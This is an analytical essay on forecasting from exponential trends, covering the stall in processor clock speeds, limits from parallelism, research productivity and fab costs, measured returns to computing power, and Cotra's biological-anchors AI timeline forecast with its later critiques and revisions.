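Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* marks the tenth anniversary of a Pentium 4 that Intel released in late 2004 and rated at 3.8 GHz (billions of cycles per second) and 115 watts. Two years earlier, people had predicted 30 GHz processors by 2010. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, predicts 10 GHz within five years, which is almost exactly what its stated doubling time of three years implies.

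The industry's roadmap had similar figures. The table compares the 2001 targets with the much lower ones in the 2007 edition, which started at 4.7 GHz and assumed growth of about 8 percent a year.

| Year | 2001 roadmap | 2007 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.4 GHz |

A forecaster who checked the 2001 projection after three years would have found it accurate, because its target for 2004 was only 5 percent above the Pentium 4's actual speed. But processors then stayed at around 4 GHz, so the target for 2013 was nearly five times too high. Even the targets in the 2007 roadmap were soon well above the speeds of processors on sale.

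Voltage was an earlier sign of trouble. The ITRS projected that high-performance chips would run at 1.0 volt in 2004, but the Pentium 4 needed between 1.2 and 1.425. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, each switch used roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much energy as it would have at 1.0 volt.

The forum post *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* investigates why the roadmap was so wrong. It finds that engineers had understood leakage long before it became critical. A 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained the problem in detail and expected it to remain manageable until 2004, but their guidelines ended that year, so they were not necessarily predicting trouble then. Engineers didn't know whether anyone would find a way around it. They did find one for another kind of leakage, through the thin insulating layer that controls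 a transistor. Work on new insulating materials began in the mid-1990s, and Intel was selling chips that used them by 2007.

The roadmap's treatment of power remains puzzling. The 2001 edition gave several reasons why clock speed couldn't keep doubling with each generation, but the post's author found that the roadmap didn't include the maximum power a chip can safely use among them until 2007. Yet ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) had already treated power as a limit on chip size, on the grounds that designers couldn't use additional circuits efficiently. The industry knew about the constraint but hadn't applied it to the clock-speed figures.

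One defence is that these were targets, not predictions. When the post's author asked Dennard whether the numbers reflected wishful thinking, he declined to judge and replied that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." A company might reasonably aim for 10 GHz even if it expected to fail, because missing the target could do it less harm than letting a rival reach it alone. But a forecaster who uses an industry's numbers needs to know whether they are targets or predictions.

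Someone who understood Dennard scaling would have known that rising clock speeds depended on falling voltage, which had a known obstacle and no known replacement. They could not have predicted the year of the stall from this, but it was enough to justify much wider error bars for clock speed than its past record suggested.

### Several cores instead of one faster processor

Chipmakers still had twice as many transistors in each generation, and they used them to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. The 2001 ITRS roadmap had already assumed several cores per chip from the 130-nanometre generation onwards, with the number doubling each generation. But it did not predict the stall in clock speed that made the extra cores so important.

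Two cores do twice the work only if the work can be divided. The computer designer Gene Amdahl expressed the limit in a formula. If a fraction p of a task has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of:

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If 10 percent of a task can't be split among cores, 16 cores make the task 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. The limit matters less when there is more data to process, because each core can run the same program on its own share. A thousand cores can easily divide up a search of a billion documents, but not a calculation in which every step needs the previous result.

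Burg and Ausubel doubt that adding cores can keep doubling performance, because only some tasks can be split efficiently among them. The doubling argument therefore still worked after 2004 for someone who needed a thousand times more total computing, but not for someone who needed a single sequence of steps to run a thousand times faster. In 2011 the National Research Council described single-sequence performance as having entered "a new era of modest improvement".

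### More researchers for the same doubling

A constant doubling time doesn't mean constant effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

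If the number of researchers rises 18-fold and the growth rate stays the same, research productivity falls to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, gives the decline in semiconductors as about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its number of researchers every ten years to keep the doubling time constant.

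In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentator objects that this makes progress look harder than it is. The commentator counts about 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, which makes chips some 32 million times denser. The next doubling adds as much density as all the previous ones combined, so it would be strange if it took no more people than the first. Measured by the density each researcher adds, productivity has risen more than a millionfold.

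Both descriptions are correct, but Bloom and colleagues' measure is the relevant one because a doubling argument depends on percentage growth. That measure also allows a rough estimate of what would happen if the research workforce stopped growing. A yearly decline of 6.8 percent means that each two-year doubling needs about 15 percent more work than the one before. If a fixed workforce took two years for the first doubling, it would take about seven years for the tenth and about 41 years for all ten, instead of 20. This assumes that the past decline came from the work getting harder, and that the work will keep getting harder at the same pace.

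That estimate is far outside the random-walk error bars for the thousand-fold example, even though it involves no sudden change. A forecaster who looked only at chip density would see no sign of trouble until the hiring stopped.

### Factories that cost more each time

The cost of a chip factory has also risen exponentially. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on DNA data that uses computing as a comparison, describes Rock's law, under which the cost of building a plant doubles about every four years. At that rate, the cost rises 32-fold in 20 years. If a plant makes the same number of chips and each has 1,024 times as many transistors, the building cost per transistor still falls by a factor of 32, but somebody has to raise 32 times as much money before the plant can make any chips.

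Sales have to grow to pay for this. In 2001 the ITRS said its roadmap had always assumed that the cost of each function on a chip would fall by about 25 percent a year and that the market would grow by about 17 percent a year. Both can happen only if customers buy about 56 percent more functions every year. A factory cost that doubles every four years grows by 19 percent a year, so a market growing by 17 percent could almost support the same number of new factories. If market growth fell to 5 percent while factory costs kept rising at the same rate, the number of new factories the industry could afford would halve in less than six years.

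Fewer companies could then stay at the leading edge, though the survivors might keep the doublings going. The larger risk is that expected sales no longer justify the next factory, even when engineers know how to build it. Moore was describing the same limit when he warned that the industry would eventually outgrow the world economy.

### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

Spending has an even larger effect on forecasts that use the total amount of computing. Total computing is the amount spent multiplied by the computing each dollar buys, so their yearly growth factors multiply too:

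growth in total computing = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Suppose the computing used for one project grows fivefold a year while price-performance grows 1.4-fold. Spending must then grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). If a project costs $100 million today, its successor in five years would cost about $58 billion. The successor would use 3,125 times as much computing, but cheaper hardware would account for a factor of only 5.4. The remaining factor of about 580 would come from a bigger budget.

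At the same rate, the cost would reach about $740 billion after two more years and around $34 trillion by the tenth year, comparable to the yearly output of the American economy. The trend must slow before then, and the table shows how much difference a slowdown makes.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in total computing | Doubling time | Increase after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 5-fold | 5 months | 3,125-fold |
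| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 172-fold |
| None | 1.4-fold | 25 months | 5.4-fold |

If budgets level off, the doubling time lengthens from five months to more than two years, even if the hardware trend doesn't change. Price-performance would also slow if Wright's law holds, so some of the hardware improvement may depend on rising budgets.

The example is close to Epoch AI's 2026 figures for training leading language models. The combined computing power of all AI chips sold grows more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year. Part of that growth comes from better price-performance, so spending on the chips must be growing by roughly 70 percent a year. At that rate, spending doubles about every 16 months, much more slowly than the cost of a leading training run does.

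These two rates can't both continue for long. If training runs grow fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, a run's share of the chips doubles every year. Starting from 1 percent of a year's chip production, a run would need all of it in under seven years. Companies can postpone this limit by also using older chips or by training for longer, but eventually chip manufacturing has to grow faster or training runs have to grow more slowly.

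Electricity imposes a similar limit. Suppose a computing centre draws 20 megawatts and the amount of computing per unit of energy also improves 1.4-fold a year. If its computing grows fivefold a year, its power demand grows about 3.6-fold a year, and after five years it needs about 11,600 megawatts, the output of more than ten large power stations. A larger investment can't increase that supply until somebody builds the stations and the lines.

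A forecast of total computing should estimate price and spending separately, each with its own error bars. The record of hardware prices covers many decades, while a few companies' decisions can start or end rapid growth in spending on a new use.

### Whether faster computers speed up chip design

Kurzweil attributed the doublings to engineers using each generation of computers to design the next. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a thought experiment to test how much this matters. He asked how much the pace of chip improvement would change if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or if they received sealed computers from 2018 that contained no knowledge from the future.

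Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would hardly change, perhaps going from 18 months to 17 or 19. He thought that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on its own computing, and that computing was therefore not what held its engineers back. In Kurzweil's model, by contrast, computers a hundred times faster should initially make knowledge grow a hundred times faster.

He compared this to buying a bond and spending the interest. The bond raises the buyer's income once. Their wealth grows exponentially only if they keep reinvesting what they earn, and quickly only if they reinvest a large share at a good rate.

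Yudkowsky also invited anyone from Intel to correct him. A commenter called Jed, who had spent two years in Intel's process engineering, replied that progress probably rose almost in proportion to computing power. Engineers have to find the slowest paths through a chip and check their fixes by simulating the physics, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel could not simply connect many old computers instead, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and harder to change. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how heavily chip designers relied on such simulations.

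In his more detailed estimate, Jed thought computers from ten years in the future would let engineers complete a design hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, which requires many physical experiments that faster computers can't speed up. He cautiously assumed the computers would have no effect on that process. His estimate therefore supports a narrower claim, that Intel would produce more designs, and more adventurous ones, without increasing the number of transistors any sooner.

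Another objection is that looking only at Intel misses most of the feedback. Faster chips help people all over the world write software and design other components, and Intel then uses the results. These effects would show up only if everyone had to use old machines, so taking fast computers away from one company for a year would not measure them.

The stall in clock speeds gives some evidence about what produces the doublings. Yudkowsky asked Jed whether Moore's law should now slow down, since Intel was no longer getting the faster individual processors it supposedly needed. Jed expected Intel to manage for another ten years because programmers had learned to spread familiar simulations across many cores, although entirely new kinds of simulation would become harder to develop. Transistor counts did keep rising after 2004, which suggests that the speed of a single processor was not a tight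 limit on the industry. But this doesn't show how much total computing power matters, because that was still growing.

Jed also observed that the time needed to design a chip had stayed about the same while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Computers could therefore have been essential to chip design without speeding up the doublings, if each improvement in the tools only offset the greater difficulty of the next design. This account fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep the same pace, even though engineers had vastly better computers.

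Yudkowsky contrasted all this with an imaginary case in which the researchers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Let y be the time they experience. If chip speed grows exponentially with their working time, and they also think at the speed of their chips, then:

dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a constant, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. In a simplified version where the researchers move to new chips after each doubling, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next nine, and the next four and a half, so infinitely many doublings would fit within three years. Physical limits would intervene before then. Yudkowsky said the scenario was not realistic, and an economist objected in the comments that it leaves out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models.

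It does show what strong feedback would look like. If someone gave these researchers chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would immediately progress 64 times faster. But Yudkowsky also had to assume that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips. If they don't, the researchers would finish their designs quickly and then wait for experiments and factories, whose speed would set the doubling time.

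## Working out what more computing power buys

Even if hardware keeps doubling on schedule, the doubling argument still requires its last two premises, that the goal takes a known amount of computing and that this amount is enough to reach it. Both depend on how results improve as computing power grows. Chess programs have improved by about the same amount with each doubling, but Go programs improved little with faster processors for years, until programmers found a method that could use the extra speed.

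### The same benefit from every doubling

Supporters of a "curve of capability" treat the chess pattern as a general rule. They argue that each doubling of a resource brings roughly the same benefit, however much there already is. Memory is their simplest example. In the late 1980s, half a megabyte doubled the memory of an Amiga 500 home computer. About twenty years later, doubling an ordinary PC's memory took 2,048 megabytes, about 4,000 times as much, and the owner noticed about the same improvement.

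Chess has better data because the Elo system rates players by their results against each other. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power goes with a rating 242 points higher, or about 73 points per doubling.

The way chess programs work helps explain this. A program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. Each extra move takes ten times as much computing, whether the computer is slow or fast.

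Go programs of the 1990s relied on knowledge their programmers had written in by hand, and some could not benefit from a faster processor. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of moves, partly at random, and favours the moves that tend to win. A faster computer can try more sequences. After that, the ratings of Go programs also rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of computing power.

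### What a rating point means

Critics objected that the equal steps come partly from the rating scale. In the Elo system, a player who leads by d points has expected odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 73 points, the gain from one doubling, means odds of about 1.5 to 1, and a lead of 730 points, the gain from ten, means about 67 to 1. Each doubling adds the same number of points but multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so a plot of the odds from the same games would show exponential growth.

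For people who want to know when a program will beat a particular champion, most of the change comes within 11 doublings of computing power. Over those doublings, the program goes from 400 rating points behind the champion to 400 points ahead, and its score against the champion rises from about 9 percent to about 91 percent.

Critics also suspected that supporters of the rule had picked examples to fit it. The examples included rockets, novels and animal brains, which have no common unit of capability. Without such a unit, almost any slow improvement can look like a constant gain per doubling.

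### Measured returns in five fields

Thompson and colleagues answer part of this criticism by using results that people had already recorded for other reasons, such as errors in temperature forecasts. The table shows the change in results that accompanied a tenfold increase in computing power in each field.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Observations | Variation that computing accounts for |
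|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
| Predicting protein structures | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 43 percentage points more successes | 33 | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

In all five fields, steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. The error in American temperature forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the error by a third of a degree, halving it again would require more than 30,000 times as much computing power. That growth would take about 30 years if computing power doubled every two years.

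The oil result can't continue for long, because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. With the same amount of computing, BP's success rate also fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier sites ran out. By these estimates, BP had to slightly more than double its computing every year just to keep its success rate constant.

Some of these estimates are fragile. Thompson and colleagues checked around 200 papers on protein structures and could get computing figures from only five. They left out three other oil companies because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable. They also chose fields where people spent heavily on computing, so the results may not apply to other fields.

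Software improved over the same decades as hardware, so the last column of the table doesn't measure how much of the progress came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a single PC processor from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. They base their case that computing causes the gains on experiments within each field. For example, American weather forecasters can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to see whether the forecast improves.

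### Better algorithms and good enough answers

A new algorithm can reduce the computing power a task needs far faster than hardware improves. In 1977 cryptographers challenged the public to find the two prime factors of a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. A well-known estimate was that a computer doing a billion of the necessary operations a second would need roughly a quadrillion years. Reducing that to one year takes about 50 doublings in speed, so a forecaster who assumed one doubling every two years would have expected to wait a century.

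A team found the factors in 1994. Seventeen years of hardware progress at that rate would have made a computer only about 360 times faster. The team also divided the work among hundreds of volunteers, but most of the gain came from a better algorithm, the quadratic sieve, which requires much less additional work as the number gets longer.

Algorithms can also improve steadily. One study of commercial software for planning problems held the hardware fixed and found that the time to solve a standard set halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. At that rate, the software became nearly 700,000 times faster over the 21 years.

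The computing power a problem requires also depends on how good the answer has to be. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities becomes extremely hard as the list grows. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about whether such problems limit AI, notes that the largest example solved exactly had 85,900 cities. But by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would accept that route, so a forecast based on the exact answer would greatly overestimate the computing power the company needs.

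New algorithms are harder to forecast than hardware, and nobody can count on one arriving. But they mostly reduce the computing power a task needs, so a requirement based on today's methods is likely to be too high by the time the hardware is ready, unless the forecaster has overlooked part of the task.

### The work that computers don't speed up

Amdahl's law, which describes how much extra cores can speed up one program, also applies to whole projects. The steps that don't depend on computing limit the speedup of a project, just as the part that has to run in sequence limits the speedup of a program.

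Suppose a carmaker takes ten months to develop a new model, with nine months of simulation followed by one month of crash tests. If its computers become 1,000 times faster, the simulations take less than seven hours, but the crash tests still take a month. The whole project becomes 9.9 times faster, and no computer could make it more than ten times faster.

Here the first doubling saves four and a half months, and the tenth saves about six hours. A forecaster who saw the first two or three doublings transform the company's schedule and expected the same from the rest would be badly wrong.

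This limit assumes the project stays the same. With faster computers, the company might simulate crashes so well that it needs fewer physical tests, or it might examine thousands of designs and produce a better car in the same ten months. The forecaster therefore has to find out which physical steps will still take time, and whether the goal is a faster project or a better product.

### How an uncertain requirement moves the date

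In the thousand-fold example, the task is ten doublings away, or 20 years at a two-year doubling time. If the task needs 1,000 times as much computing as estimated, that adds ten doublings and moves the date to year 40.

Even a much smaller error in the requirement matters as much as the uncertainty in the hardware. The random-walk model gave a standard error of 5.5 years on the date. If the requirement has a standard error of a factor of ten, that alone makes the date uncertain by 6.6 years, and the two together come to about 8.6 years if they are independent. If the requirement's standard error is a factor of 1,000, the total is about 21 years, and better hardware data would hardly reduce it.

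Years of failed attempts at a task give a forecaster reason to doubt the lowest estimates of the computing power it needs, but not the highest. If the task needed 1,000 times less computing power than the forecaster thought, today's computers would already be powerful enough, and people would probably have noticed unless nobody had tried or the software was missing.

### Cotra's biological anchors

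*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is one of the most influential recent forecasts of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution.

Her main method starts from the human brain. Her central estimate of the brain's computing power was 10^15 FLOP a second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times more, because existing designs seemed less sophisticated than the brain. She used existing neural networks to estimate that a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, or adjustable numbers.

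The computing needed for training then follows from a multiplication:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computing the model does for each second of experience. D is the number of rounds of training data, which rises with the number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon", or how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. H may be as short as a word or so for writing grammatical English, and as long as years for some other skills.

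If training needs one round of data per parameter and the horizon is 30 seconds, the requirement is 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 FLOP. If the horizon is a year, the requirement is about a million times higher. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

She also considered other comparisons and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists them as follows.

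| Basis for the estimate | Central estimate in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
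| All computing by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion, or 43 doublings. For the evolutionary figure, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each had, on average, the computing power of a nematode worm.

She combined three trends to turn computing requirements into dates. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly to 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Before any of these trends reached its limit, "effective compute" (the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow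 about 2.5-fold a year.

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation gives a date of about 2049. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The estimate with the largest weight, 3 × 10^34, is 300 billion times as much, which would take about 29 years to reach at 2.5-fold growth a year. Cotra's full model gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, and she chose 2050 as her median.

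### Yudkowsky's criticism and Cotra's revision

Yudkowsky rejected the method, and *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, covers the dispute. Yudkowsky objected that the amount of computing in a brain is little help in estimating what a differently designed machine needs. He also expected a new approach to change the requirement in a way that no trend in algorithms would capture, as had happened when AI researchers moved from hand-written rules to search and then to deep learning. He thought Cotra's dates were too late because such a change could only make the goal easier to reach.

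The two sides disagree about whether combining many uncertain guesses helps. If an estimate multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, some errors cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 post that sides with Yudkowsky, accepts this but points out that it works only if every guess is that good. If one guess is unrelated to the real requirement, careful work on the other four can't fix the answer. The post treats the nematode calculation as a sign that the whole process had gone wrong.

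To judge how far AI fell short of the brain, Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's blog, that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. The requirement was meant to be for the algorithms of 2020, so if the same evidence would have supported the same figure in 2000, starting the trend in 2020 was partly arbitrary.

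In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the forecast but still found its method useful for the more modest purpose of setting limits on the date. Training one huge model is a brute-force approach, so the date at which it becomes affordable can serve as a rough latest date if cheaper methods might work first. That defence still holds if AI arrives well before 2050, but it doesn't justify the low probabilities that the model gave to early dates.

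In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040, ten years earlier than her estimate of two years before. She gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, thought that training with short horizons might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. The first two changes concern how much computing power transformative AI requires rather than the hardware.

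### The inputs that proved wrong

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison that John Crox had made with data from Epoch AI. Crox examined Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's original.

Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computing. They did not account for companies training their models for longer, but the largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient a year, while Crox put the figure at 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the expected 3.6-fold.

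Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, already an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

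Over a decade, growth of 200 percent a year multiplies a quantity by more than 4,000 times as much as growth of 30 percent a year does. In the simplified calculation, correcting only the growth rate for algorithms moves the date from about 2049 to about 2035, and using 10.7-fold growth moves it to 2031. Crox got 2030 when he put the new figures into Davidson's model.

Such fast growth also makes errors in the requirement matter less. A 1,000-fold error moves the date by about seven and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but by less than three years if it grows 10.7-fold. Alexander found that dropping every biological comparison except the most plausible one barely changes the result, since the extreme estimates roughly cancel out. A forecast that assumes such fast growth depends most on how long the growth will last.

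None of this confirms the biological comparisons. Alexander judges the old date mainly against what forecasters expected in 2026, so the agreement on 2030 is only between forecasts. Researchers can check how much effective compute has grown, but nobody can check how much transformative AI needs until somebody builds it.

The revised growth rate also has better support than the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that algorithmic progress halves, every six to eight months, the computing that language models need. These figures remain uncertain because the companies with the best algorithms may also use the most computing, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

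Forecasters could have noticed the weak point earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised Cotra's model for using single values instead of ranges, which made the result look too certain. He also expected faster progress in algorithms. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he altered Cotra's code and eventually put his own median date for human-level AI at 2030 or earlier.

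### AI progress up to late 2026

People who expected more computing to keep producing better AI have a better record than those who doubted it. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later, with roughly 7,500 times the computing power that Deep Blue had used for chess. Processors had improved about 100-fold in that time, and the other factor of 75 came from using more of them. The writer Ramez Naam used protein folding to argue that the difficulty of real problems grows too steeply for a sudden leap in machine intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted protein structures with high accuracy, using a better method and far more computing than earlier programs.

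Alexander also thinks Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress. The one important change he sees since her forecast came in 2024, when companies began to get much better answers by letting models do more computing after receiving a question. He considers this too small to count as the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky predicted. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees, because the change affected how much capability a given amount of training produces. A reader of that post replied that the extra computing soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far the method can go. The dispute can't be settled until one side says in advance how large a change would count as a new approach.

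The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's data, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year over that period, each doubling brought roughly four points. As in chess and weather forecasting, the score rose by steady amounts as compute multiplied.

A single score also hides differences between tasks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If the scales are comparable, the gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress. A forecaster therefore needs to know what a particular task requires,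 which an overall score can't show.

### Why scores, task lengths and economic effects grow differently

Progress looks much faster when researchers measure it by the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a doubling about every five months. (By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so the later trend is harder to read.)

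Task length can grow exponentially while the index rises steadily. At these rates, each doubling of task length corresponds to about six more points on the index, so the index rises roughly with the logarithm of task length. Neither measure alone can show whether AI is "really" improving linearly or exponentially, just as neither ratings nor odds alone can show this for a chess player.

Some forecasters now use task length in place of comparisons with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that uses METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The estimate starts from what AI systems can already do, which is a clear improvement on brain comparisons, but forecasters still have to guess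 which task length would be enough.

Economic effects follow a third pattern, because they depend on which tasks a business needs done. A hypothetical office spends 60 percent of its working time on tasks that take less than an hour, 30 percent on tasks that take between an hour and a 40-hour week, and 10 percent on longer ones. The table applies Amdahl's law to this office, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length almost instantly, that people do the rest, and that recent trends continue.

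| Measure | At the start | About 27 months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 150 | 181 | 31 points |
| Longest task AI can do | 1 hour | 40 hours | 40-fold |
| Greatest possible speed-up of the office | 2.5 times | 10 times | 4-fold |

Even these figures are too favourable to the AI, because METR's main measure requires it to succeed only half the time. If a job consists of ten such tasks in a row, the whole job succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. The office would have to use some of the time it saved to check and repair the work. Raising the success rate of each task from 50 to 99 percent would make the whole job succeed about 90 percent of the time, even with tasks of the same length.

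Businesses also need time to reorganise. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the PC by nearly every measure he considers, so he takes ten years as a simple estimate of the same gap for AI. He thinks it could be shorter because AI, unlike a PC, can help businesses adopt it.

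## From one cure to every cure

People who forecast what computing will achieve often point to the part of a problem it has already solved and expect it to solve the rest. A simple version of this argument in medicine is that doctors can cure diseases that used to kill, researchers keep finding new cures, and the number of diseases is finite, so every disease will eventually have a cure.

Even if all of that is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first cure takes one year and each later cure takes twice as long as the one before. Another cure is always on the way, but the twentieth arrives after about a million years. The argument also requires the remaining diseases to be about as easy to cure as the earlier ones, which depends on how much the diseases have in common.

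### When one cure leads to others

Antibiotics are the best evidence for the argument. Penicillin kills many kinds of bacteria by stopping them from building cell walls, which human cells don't have. This is why it can cure syphilis and also treat scarlet fever and some kinds of pneumonia. Vaccines all work by exposing the immune system to a harmless version of a germ, or a piece of it, so that the body will recognise the real germ later.

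Even a shared method can take a long time to spread. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, but the next vaccines came from Louis Pasteur's laboratory around 1880. Doctors now have vaccines against more than 20 diseases, yet about 40 years of work on HIV have not produced one.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that biologists have many more shared methods to find. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Researchers can redirect it from one gene to another, so a single discovery may lead to treatments for many genetic diseases.

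The argument is weakest when each disease has its own mechanism. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia each come from a single molecular fault, while cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's do not. Cancer alone is over 200 different diseases, and a treatment that works on one may not work on another.

Researchers can't be sure how long the list is, and so far, learning more about cancer has made the problem look bigger. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology that scientists once pictured cancer as a single cell that mutates and multiplies. They have since learned that tumours also involve the immune system and the blood supply, and that different parts of one tumour can behave differently.

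Researchers also tend to cure the easiest diseases first, so early cures would arrive even if most diseases were almost impossible to cure. Anyone who judges the remaining diseases by the cured ones will probably be too optimistic, unless a new method has made the hard cases easier.

### A thousand diseases

A simple model shows how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 diseases and a research budget that starts at the cost of one cure a year and doubles every decade. If the first cure costs one unit, total spending after t years is:

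spending = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1)

If every cure requires the same resources, the full list requires 1,000 units and the last cure arrives after about 61 years. Half the cures come in the final ten years.

Now suppose each cure costs 1 percent more than the one before. The first n cures then cost 100 × (1.01^n − 1) units in total. The thousandth costs over 20,000 times as much as the first, the full list costs about 2.1 million units, and the last cure arrives after about 171 years. If researchers instead learned enough from each cure to make the next one cost 1 percent less, the full list would cost 100 units and take about 30 years.

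| | Each cure 1% cheaper | Equal cost | Each cure 1% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures after 10 years | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| After 20 years | 56 | 43 | 36 |
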